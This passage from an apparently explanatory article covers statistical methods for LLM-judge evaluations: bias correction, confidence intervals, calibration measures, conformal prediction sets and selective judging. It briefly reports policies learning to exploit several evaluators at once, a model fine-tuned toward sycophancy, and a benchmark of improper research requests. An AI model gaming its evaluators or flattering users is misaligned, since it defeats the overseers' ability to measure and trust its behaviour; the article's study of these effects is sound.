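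A bad judge can nevertheless make the original method less precise than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a weight λ:

estimate = human average on the validation set + λ × (judge's average on the test set − judge's average on the validation set)

With λ = 0, this is the human-only estimate, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. The tuned version picks the λ that minimizes the variance, so it relies less on the judge when the judge is poor. In the example, the best λ is about 0.52. All the methods below estimate 50% from the same data, but their precision differs:

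| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ± 10.3 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | ± 6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 6.8 points |
| Tuned version | ± 5.7 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order of the three methods that use the judge holds generally. With a random validation sample and an imperfect judge that does better than chance, the original prediction-powered estimate always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. For yes-or-no verdicts, no standard method is more precise than the tuned version. The human labels alone can be more or less precise than Rogan-Gladen and the original prediction-powered method, depending on the judge's accuracy.

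Without a judge, it would take about 291 human labels to get a margin of 5.7 points, so the judge's saving is still modest, at a little under a third. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner et al., 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The paper reports even smaller savings in practice. Teams that evaluate the newest models often face this limit because no better model is available to act as the judge.

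Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes, and the researchers used a random 10% of them as the validation set. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, whose J ranged from only 0.14 to 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
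|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35–44 points |
| Tuned version | 27–30 points |

The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were almost uninformative because they covered most of the range from 0 to 100%. The tuned version was about three times as precise, with coverage close to 90%. However, applying the usual formula for a proportion to the 41 to 49 human votes alone gives an interval only about 23 to 26 points wide. These judges therefore seem not to have reduced the number of human labels needed, perhaps because there were too few votes to choose λ well.

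### What each method assumes

Rogan-Gladen has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the validation set is not a random sample of the answers under evaluation. Suppose a team reuses an old validation set in which half the answers were right, but 80% of the new model's answers are right. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are still 0.90 and 0.70, it will accept 78% of the new answers. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, which gives the correct 80%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's average error on the old set, which was 10 points, and gives 68%. The tuned version gives about 60% because it gives more weight to the old human labels.

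The average error changed because it depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, even when the judge's error rates stay the same.

| | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
| What must be the same in the validation and test sets | The judge's sensitivity and specificity | The judge's average error |
| Suitable validation set | Right and wrong answers on which the judge errs at its usual rates | A random sample of the evaluated answers, or one with known weights |
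| If the share of right answers differs between the sets | Still correct | Biased |
| If the judge is poor | Very wide intervals | The tuned version relies mostly on the human labels |

For a new random sample, the tuned version is the better choice because it makes the fewest assumptions and gives the narrowest interval. Rogan-Gladen is for teams that have to reuse old labels, and it works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers. They might differ if, for example, the new model writes longer or more persuasive answers.

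Both methods can handle more than yes-or-no verdicts, but Rogan-Gladen then needs many more error rates. With six grades, a team has to estimate 30 rates, one for each pairing of a deserved grade with a different grade the judge might give. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme grades, and used 200 validation items to correct its grading of 1,000 items. The judge gave "weak accept" to about 312 items when only 250 deserved it, and the correction reduced the count to about 265. Rare grades would need a larger validation set, or the team could merge them.

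### Comparing two models on the same questions

Comparing two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap, as readers often do, can be misleading even when every answer has been graded correctly. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, and A gets 800 right while B gets 840 right. Their 95% intervals overlap, at 77.5% to 82.5% for A and 81.7% to 86.3% for B. But the 95% interval for the difference, even if we treat the two results as independent, runs from 0.6 to 7.4 points in favor of B.

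The two scores are unlikely to be off by their full margins in opposite directions at once, so the margins of 2.5 and 2.3 points combine to √(2.5² + 2.3²), or 3.4 points, instead of 4.8. Overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equally good.

An interval for the difference that contains zero doesn't show that two models are equivalent. If it runs from −1 to +5 points, a lead of five points is still possible. To claim equivalence, a team should decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, such as two points. It then has to show that the whole interval lies between −2 and +2.

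Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts the models' scores question by question. The standard error then comes from the spread of these differences:

standard error = standard deviation of (score of B − score of A) / √n

Suppose both models get 760 questions right, only A gets another 40 right, and only B gets another 80 right. The paired interval for B's lead runs from 1.9 to 6.1 points, compared with 0.6 to 7.4 without pairing. Pairing narrows the interval because models tend to get the same questions wrong, so much of the variation due to the choice of questions cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

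Miller also calculates how many questions a paired comparison needs. In the paper's example, an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference requires 969 questions. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 for the differences. Its assumed correlation of 0.5 implies a variance of 1/12, which reduces the requirement to about 727 questions. This corrected number applies only if a model's score on each question has no randomness. If each model instead gives one randomly sampled answer per question, the same assumptions require about 3,600 questions.

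Averaging several answers to each question reduces this randomness. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimates that on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant difference between a typical pair of models is about 12 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Wang also finds that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. A reader who sees only separate intervals can therefore use one score's margin of error as a rough threshold for a significant difference. The difference would have to be about twice as large for the intervals not to overlap.

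### Sharing one error estimate between models

When a judge does the grading, a comparison also depends on whether the judge makes the same errors on both models. If it does, the raw difference is J times the true one, as explained earlier, so the correction only has to divide by J:

x_B − x_A = (y_B − y_A) / J

A team then needs human labels for only one model's answers. The interval also looks precise. Suppose a judge with the sensitivity and specificity of the worked example had accepted the 800 and 840 answers in the last example. The corrected difference would be 6.7 points, with a margin of 3.6 points from the test set alone. Including the uncertainty from the 200 validation labels would raise the margin only to 3.7 points.

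But this interval does not account for the possibility that the judge treats the two models differently. Dividing by a positive J also never changes the sign of the raw difference, so if the judge scores the worse model higher, the shared correction makes the error larger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions with written reasoning. Judges saw the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The reference labels came from the answer key, and a random third of the questions was the validation set. For the shared correction, Fiedler measured the judge's errors on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models.

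The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Math | Biology | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 | +1.2 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | +9.3 (+5.6 to +12.8) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) |
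| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |

In biology, Gemma was actually better than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. With the second judge, Gemma 4 31B, it was 21.8 points behind. The raw scores had already ranked Qwen higher, because Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

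Fiedler derives the error that results from applying model B's error rates to model A:

bias = (x_A × difference in sensitivity − (1 − x_A) × difference in specificity) / J_B

Both differences are A's value minus B's. For Gemma in biology, the formula gives (0.766 × (−0.242) − 0.234 × (−0.047)) / 0.382, or about −46 points. The shared correction actually put Gemma's score 52 points too low, so the formula explains most of the error. A low J is dangerous because the formula divides any mismatch between the models by J.

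### Checking whether error rates can be shared

To check whether two models can share error rates, Fiedler proposes estimating J for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the team should not share the error rates. In biology, the difference in J was −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13), so the interval excluded zero. The check requires some labels for both models, so sharing error rates saves fewer labels than it would without the check.

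An interval that includes zero is much weaker evidence that sharing a correction is safe. In math, the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.02, yet the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind when the models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats the check as necessary but not sufficient.

The check can also miss differences in the judge's error rates, because two models can have the same J but different sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on model A, but 0.70 and 0.90 on model B. J is 0.60 for both, but correcting A's score with B's rates makes it 33 points too high by Fiedler's formula. The engineering results show a milder case. The interval for the difference in J included zero (−0.25 to 0.04), but the judge's specificity was clearly lower for Gemma, by 0.16 (0.07 to 0.25). The shared correction turned a true lead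 of 1.2 points into one of 20.8. Teams should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately as well as J.

Tuned prediction-powered inference avoids this problem because it uses labels for each model's own answers. In the table it used no more labels than the shared correction, because Fiedler labeled half as many questions for each model. It was the most dependable method overall, but in biology it overstated Gemma's lead by about ten points, and its interval missed the true value. Fiedler links this failure to the poor judge. An unlucky split of the questions seems at least as likely a cause, because the method is valid even with a poor judge and the study used only one split per subject. The validation and test sets did differ somewhat. Given the error rates on the validation set, Mistral Large should have accepted about 88% of Qwen's test answers in biology, but it accepted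 83%.

### When the judge finds no failures

Safety tests often end with no observed failures. The usual formula then gives a margin of error of zero, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that intervals based on the normal distribution are usually far too narrow on small test sets, and a zero margin is an extreme case of this problem.

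A better upper bound comes from asking how high the failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 responses contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, a sample of this size would contain no failures less than 5% of the time.

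This assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches 80%, the team sees failures at a rate of 0.8 × p, and the bound rises to 3 / (1,000 × 0.8), or about 0.375%. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 responses with no flagged failures if the grader were perfect, and about 3,750 with this one.

The grader's sensitivity is also an estimate, often a rough one because failures are rare. If the 80% comes from catching 40 of 50 known failures, its 95% interval runs from about 66% to 90%. One cautious approach combines the lower end of this interval with a 97.5% upper bound on the rate of detected failures, about 0.37% for 1,000 responses. The upper bound on the true failure rate is then 0.37% / 0.66, or about 0.56%. The combined chance of error is still at most 5%.

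The grader's specificity does not appear in these formulas because false alarms can only add flags. But a grader with a specificity of 0.99 should raise about ten false alarms in 1,000 harmless responses, and the chance that it raises none is about 1 in 23,000. If it flags nothing, it is probably behaving differently than it did in the validation study, and it may also be missing more failures.

The responses must also be independent. If the 1,000 prompts are 20 variations on each of 50 scenarios, and a model that fails on one variation of a scenario fails on all of them, the test contains only 50 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 5.8%, even with a perfect grader.

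## What the confidence attached to a single verdict means

The intervals in the previous section describe scores averaged over many verdicts. Someone deciding whether to block a single response needs to know how likely the verdict on that response is to be right. Evaluators can attach a confidence value to each verdict, but a team has to compare these values with reference labels before treating them as probabilities.

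### Margins, token probabilities and stated percentages

A reward model's confidence is the probability that raters would prefer one answer to another, calculated from the difference between the two answers' scores using the Bradley-Terry formula. This probability can be well calibrated for preferences and still mislead about which answer is correct.

An LLM judge's confidence can be the probability it gives to the token (a small piece of text) that contains its verdict, such as "True" or "False". It can also be a percentage that the judge states when asked. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and poorly calibrated on the other. Authors should therefore state which one they tested.

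Researchers disagree about whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities are the better signal. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work found stated confidence too high across models and subjects. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence is a poor signal in models trained with reinforcement learning, and usually worse than their token probabilities. Other studies favor stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) offers one reason for the conflict: which signal looks better can depend on how researchers measure them, even for the same answers.

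### Reliability diagrams, calibration error and the Brier score

To check calibration, researchers group verdicts by confidence and count how many in each group were right. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 points |

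A reliability diagram plots the share right against the confidence. A perfectly calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal, while this judge's lie below it because the judge is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group:

ECE = 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.5 points

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. A wrong verdict at 95% adds 0.9025 to the sum, and a right one adds only 0.0025. Lower is better on both measures, but they can rank judges differently:

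| Judge | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The judge in the example | 11.5 points | 0.207 |
| The same judge, with confidences changed to 55%, 70% and 80% | 0 | 0.193 |
| A judge that is also right 72% of the time and always gives 72% | 0 | 0.202 |

The last judge is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which verdicts to check. The Brier score distinguishes this judge from the corrected one, but ECE does not. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) warns about this weakness of ECE and notes that the Brier score usually stays above zero even with perfect calibration, so it is hard to interpret without a comparison.

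AUROC measures how well a judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which verdicts are right.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, report both measures for three judges, now old, that chose between pairs of chatbot answers from the benchmark AlpacaEval:

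| Judge | Agreement with human majority | ECE, token / stated | AUROC, token / stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 72% | 21.7 / 21.5 points | 0.64 / 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64% | 29.3 / 30.6 points | 0.58 / 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 62% | 37.4 / 41.4 points | 0.46 / 0.49 |

GPT-4-turbo's token probabilities and stated percentages had almost the same expected calibration error (ECE). But the token probabilities were clearly better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, so a team choosing by ECE alone would have missed the difference. Neither kind of confidence helped with Mistral-7B.

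Small differences in ECE are often noise. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained a model to agree with wrong answers and measured its calibration on 1,000 exam questions. ECE rose from 9.7 points (95% interval 7.5 to 12.6) before the training to 10.3 (8.2 to 13.5) after it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Chance also usually makes ECE greater than zero, even for a perfectly calibrated judge. In a group of 100 verdicts that are each right with probability 80%, the observed share differs from 80% by about 3 points on average, so testing the judge on ten such groups would give an ECE of about 3 points. Authors should report the number of verdicts and groups along with the ECE, and an interval if possible.

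### Temperature scaling

A common way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling. It converts a confidence p into log-odds, divides them by a number T (the temperature), and converts the result back:

z = log(p / (1 − p))

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

For a reward model, z is the margin. A temperature T above 1 pulls every confidence toward 50%. In the example above, a temperature of 2 turns 95% into 81%, 80% into 67% and 60% into 55%. These are close to the observed shares of 80%, 70% and 55%, and the ECE falls from 11.5 to 1.7 points. A team should choose T on one set of labels and measure the ECE on another.

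Temperature scaling never changes a verdict or the ranking of verdicts by confidence. It therefore leaves accuracy and AUROC unchanged, and it cannot make the confidence better at separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

Platt scaling is a slight extension that multiplies the margin by one fitted number and adds another. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 examples of how chatbot users reacted to answers, then applied Platt scaling to it. They fitted the two numbers on half of RM-Bench Normal, a benchmark of answer pairs, and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half. ArmoRM, an older reward model, had an ECE of 8.81%. With 1,000 pairs in ten groups, an error as low as 2.76% would be hard to distinguish from perfect calibration.

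The 2.76% applies only to new pairs from the benchmark that supplied the fitting data. WildReward's accuracy is 77% to 78% on RM-Bench Normal, depending on the model's size, but only 61% to 66% on JudgeBench. The same conversion would make it overconfident on JudgeBench unless its margins are also smaller there.

ECE varies widely between models of the same size. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), three evaluators with 32 billion parameters had ECEs of 26.7%, 10.6% and 5.2% on RewardBench. The best calibrated was also the most accurate. These figures use scores reduced to three levels (bad, normal and good), so they are not comparable with WildReward's.

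### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution as the policy writes it. Users often read the score as the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer from that point. Park and colleagues tested this reading for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on the math benchmark MATH500 and on harder AIME competition problems. They had six policies finish each partial solution many times and compared the share of correct answers with the score.

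The scores were mostly too high. The table shows each policy's ECE and the share of problems that policy solves in a single attempt.

| Policy | MATH500: solved | MATH500: ECE | AIME: solved | AIME: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 27.9 points | 0.4% | 23.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 23.7 points | 2.7% | 28.4 points |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 13.1 points | 7.8% | 47.6 points |
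| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 15.5 points | 9.3% | 40.1 points |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 11.0 points | 14.1% | 50.8 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 9.8 points | 8.9% | 35.5 points |

Park and colleagues write that the overestimation is worst for weaker policies and harder problems. The error is largest for the weakest policies on MATH500, but on AIME the pattern is closer to the reverse, with the largest error for the policy that solves the most problems. Perhaps the stronger policies' failed attempts look more convincing, while the weakest policy's attempts are visibly poor.

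Overestimation does no harm if the scores only rank several solutions, because ranking depends on their order alone. It matters when the score determines how many attempts a policy gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

N = log(0.01) / log(1 − p)

This gives 7 attempts if p is 50% and 44 if p is 10%. If the reward model gives 50% when the truth is 10%, the policy gets 7 attempts and has only a 52% chance of solving the problem. Uncorrected scores also led to too few attempts in the experiments. Llama-3.2-1B solved 48% of MATH500 when it made 64 attempts per problem and the reward model picked the best. When the uncorrected scores set the number of attempts, it made about one per problem and solved 23%. With corrected scores, it made about 41 and solved 46%.

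Temperature scaling and similar methods did not work well on AIME, because they apply the same correction to every problem. Park and colleagues instead retrained the reward model's output layer on solutions to 500 other math problems. This reduced the ECE to 9 to 15 points on MATH500 and to below 10 on AIME. For Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, it fell to 0.4 points, but that model solves only 0.4% of the problems, so always predicting failure would do about as well.

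### Disagreement among several models

Another way to estimate confidence is to check whether several evaluators agree. To do this with reward models, developers often train several versions with different random starting points or data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, uses the average of the versions' scores as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty.

Suppose two answers have average scores of 2.0 and 1.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. Within one standard deviation, their scores range from 1.6 to 2.4 and from 0.6 to 1.4, so the margin runs from 0.2 to 1.8. The formula turns this into a preference probability between 55% and 86%, with a central estimate of 73%. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the ranges overlap and the probability runs from 45% to 90%. *RewardUQ* counts a verdict as confident only if the ranges do not overlap.

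The versions need a common zero point for this to work. If one version scores every answer ten points higher than the others do, the standard deviation will be large even though they all rank the answers the same way. *RewardUQ* therefore trains each version to center its scores on zero. No method was best in all the paper's tests. Starting from a model already trained to score answers often mattered more than the choice of method, at least for methods that train only a small part of the model.

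Researchers can also combine several answers from a single judge. Jung and colleagues prompted a judge five times, each time with five example verdicts from a different human annotator, and averaged the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, the ECE fell from 21.7 to 9.5 points and the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.72. They call the method "Simulated Annotators", but the annotators' preferences explain little of the gain, since the ECE still fell to 11.3 points and the AUROC rose to 0.71 when the verdicts in the examples were random.

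Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. The design-effect formula from the section on validation studies then gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges

All nine judges were right on 290 of 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when they were unanimous. Using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared errors.

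Shared errors also limit ensembles in training. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) and *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) both found that a policy can learn to exploit several evaluators at once.

### Prediction sets

For grades on a scale, a team may prefer a range of plausible grades to a probability. Split conformal prediction produces such ranges from a validation set, without assumptions about how the judge works. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied it to judges' ratings, as did Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*. Their version works as follows for grades from 1 to 5 and a target of 90%:

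1. Collect a validation set of n items with a grade from the judge and one from humans.
2. Compute the absolute difference between the two grades for each item.
3. Sort the differences from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold q.
4. For a new item, list every grade within q of the judge's grade. This list is the prediction set.

With 99 validation items, q is the 90th smallest difference. Suppose the judge matches the human grade on 50 items, is off by one on 38 and off by two on 11. Then q is 2. If the judge gives a new item a 5, the prediction set is 3, 4 and 5. If it gives a 3, the set is the whole scale.

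The method works because the new item's difference is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order, provided the item comes from the same source as the validation items. The difference therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and when it is, the set contains the human grade.

Gupta and Kumar tested four judges on 240 summaries of 30 news articles. The sets reached the 90% target for every judge and every criterion, but many of them were too wide to be useful:

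| Criterion | Average number of grades in the set, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.8–3.2 |
| Coherence | 3.0–4.5 |
| Consistency with the article | 4.5–5.0 |
| Fluency | 4.8–5.0 |

A set with all five grades always contains the right one, so coverage means little without the size of the sets. The wide sets for fluency are only partly due to the judges. Gupta and Kumar note that nearly all the summaries were fluent. If the human grades were mostly 4 or 5, a set containing just those two grades might have reached the target coverage without any judge.

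Gupta and Kumar also recommend using the width of the set as a warning sign for single items, because width and error had a correlation of 0.576 across all their data. But most of this correlation reflects differences between the criteria. Within each criterion, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance.

The low figures follow from the method. Once q is fixed, the width depends only on the judge's grade. With a q of 2, a grade of 3 always gives a set of five grades, a 2 or 4 gives four, and a 1 or 5 gives three. Sending items with wide sets to a human would therefore mean sending all the items with middling grades. Different judges tended to give wide sets to the same summaries, possibly just because they gave those summaries similar grades. Gupta and Kumar instead interpret this agreement as a sign that the summaries are hard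 to grade. To reflect an item's difficulty, the width would have to depend on other information, such as the judge's token probabilities.

### Why coverage holds only on average

The 90% is an average over all items. Suppose 80% of items are easy and their sets contain the human grade 97% of the time, while the sets for the hard 20% contain it only 62% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62%, or 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the human grade is missing from 38% of the sets for hard items.

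A team that needs 90% coverage for one group of items, such as medical questions, can compute a separate threshold from validation items in that group. Each group needs enough labeled items, and coverage is still only an average over the group. The team cannot narrow a group down to a single item, because it would need many labeled items exactly like the new one.

The guarantee also averages over possible validation sets. With 99 validation items and finely graded scores, the true coverage of a team's threshold is typically about 3 points above or below 90%.

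### Circular preferences

Gupta and Kumar also looked for a sign of error that requires no human labels. If a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A, any ranking of the three summaries must contradict at least one of those verdicts. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all three preferences, however confident the judge was in each.

The four judges compared every pair among eight summaries of each article. Depending on the judge and criterion, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were circular, and 33% to 67% of articles had at least one circular triple. Even a low rate of circular triples can affect many articles, because eight summaries form 56 triples. If 2% of triples were circular at random, about two-thirds of articles would contain at least one.

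On one article, 30% of Mistral-Small's triples for coherence were circular, more than the 25% that random choices would produce, so its verdicts on that article deserve little trust. A judge with no circular triples can still be unreliable, since one that always preferred the longer summary would never produce any.

### Selective judging

If confidence carries some information, a team can accept only the confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge or a human. The idea of declining uncertain cases is old, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1970 paper by Chow. It trades the number of verdicts for their accuracy, as the judge in the calibration example shows:

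| Lowest confidence accepted | Share judged | Right among those judged |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 72% |
| 80% | 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 50% | 80% |

This judge never reaches 90% accuracy, even if it keeps only verdicts with 95% confidence. The threshold therefore has to come from labeled data. Jung and colleagues choose it as follows:

1. Set a target, such as 90% agreement with the human majority, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%.
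2. Collect a validation set. They used 500 items in their main experiments.
3. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999. Count the judge's errors among the verdicts above it and compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before the bound exceeds 10%.

Suppose 200 validation verdicts have confidence above a threshold and 12 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 6% and its upper bound is about 8.8%, which is below the limit, so the threshold is acceptable. With 16 errors, the observed rate would still be below the limit at 8%, but the upper bound would exceed it at about 11%, so the threshold would fail.

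In Jung and colleagues' full method, a cheap judge sees each item first. If that judge's confidence is below its threshold, the item goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and if no judge is confident enough, the item gets no verdict. The table shows results for pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with a target of 90% agreement. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random divisions of the data.

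| Method | Share judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, accepting verdicts with at least 90% confidence | 90% | 42% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold chosen from the observed error rate | 58% | 48% |
| Three judges in sequence, thresholds chosen from the upper bound | 56% | 91% |

Choosing a threshold from the observed error rate fails about half the time, because that rate is as likely to be too low as too high. In this comparison, the three judges covered almost as many pairs when the threshold was based on the upper bound instead, and the two cheaper ones, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, supplied more than half of the verdicts.

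The guarantee is that, for at least 90% of possible validation sets, accepted verdicts will agree with the human majority at least 90% of the time. This is stronger than the conformal guarantee above, which only averages over validation sets. But it too applies to accepted verdicts as a group, not to each one, and it assumes the validation items come from the same source as the new ones.

Out of 10,000 pairs of summaries, about 4,400 would get no verdict, and people would have to judge them. If the team drops these pairs instead, its results describe an easier set of items. In Jung and colleagues' check on chatbot answers, an average of 90% of human annotators sided with the majority on pairs that the judges accepted, compared with 82% on pairs they declined. A ranking of models based only on accepted verdicts could therefore differ from one based on all verdicts.

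Later work extends the approach. *SCOPE* (2026) applies it to pairwise verdicts, using a confidence measure designed to cancel the judge's bias between the two options. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has judges check factual answers and lets an uncertain judge search the web and try again before abstaining. The table shows how many of Qwen3-8B's answers the judge Qwen3-14B could grade under different limits on the error rate.

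| Error limit | TriviaQA | HotpotQA (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 15% | 98% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% |

Web search raised the share judged on HotpotQA from 35% to 86% at the 20% limit. But under a strict limit, the judge could judge almost none of the hard questions.

Averaged over 100 runs, the error rate stayed within the limit in every configuration. However, the guarantee concerns how often a single run exceeds the limit, which an average does not show. The proof also covers only thresholds fixed in advance, but the main results use the best pair found in a search over many. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. The error rates are measured against labels from another language model, which compared each answer with a known correct one.

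Strict limits also require many labels. By the zero-failure bound from the previous section, a 5% limit requires at least 59 accepted validation verdicts with no errors, and a 1% limit requires at least 299.

A report on selective judging should give the threshold, the share judged and the accuracy on that share, because any one of them can look good while the others are poor. Peng and colleagues provide all three for WildReward on RM-Bench Normal. When they kept only verdicts with a margin of at least 0.2, about half remained, and 87% of those were right. The accuracy on all pairs is also worth reporting, because readers can use it to work out the accuracy on the excluded pairs. WildReward's accuracy on all pairs was 77% to 78%, so its accuracy on the excluded half must have been only about 67% to 70%.

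## Where a validation result stops applying

A validation study measures a judge on particular items, with a particular prompt and model version. People then apply the result to something at least slightly different, such as next month's responses or a new model. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge can lose agreement with people even if the judge itself stays the same, because the cases it grades change. How much of the original result still holds depends on what has changed:

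| What changes | What may still hold | Under what assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of right and wrong answers | Sensitivity and specificity | Right answers are as easy to recognize as before, and so are wrong ones |
| Topic or language | Sensitivity and specificity | The judge errs as often on the new topic or in the new language |
| Models that write the answers | Sensitivity and specificity | The new models' answers and mistakes resemble the old ones' |
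| Wording of the rubric or prompt | The judge's ranking of items | The new wording raises or lowers all scores by a similar amount |
| Judge version | The judge's ranking of items | The new version is stricter or more lenient by a similar amount everywhere |

A team that changes only the judge can run the new one on the same items and compare it with the old human labels, which are still valid, but it needs new labels if the answers change.

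### A different mix of right and wrong answers

Raw agreement and kappa depend on the mix of right and wrong answers, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones agrees with the labels 80% of the time if half the answers are right (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70), and 88% of the time if 90% of them are. A team that knows the error rates and can estimate the new mix can calculate the new agreement without further labels.

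This calculation fails if the wrong answers become harder to recognize. Suppose 60% of the wrong answers in the validation set contain obvious errors, which the judge catches 90% of the time, and 40% contain subtle errors, which it catches 40% of the time. Its specificity is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40, or 0.70. A stronger model makes fewer obvious errors. If 80% of its wrong answers contain subtle errors, the specificity drops to 0.50, even though the judge catches each kind of error as often as before. Medical researchers call this a spectrum effect. For example, a test that detects advanced disease may miss early disease.

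### New kinds of requests and new authors

Agreement can vary a lot within one study, as it did in the human audit for *SciIntBench*. The benchmark presents improper research requests in four framings, from most overt to most covert, along with a benign version. GPT-5.5 judged whether each response complied or refused, and three people labeled about 200 responses per framing.

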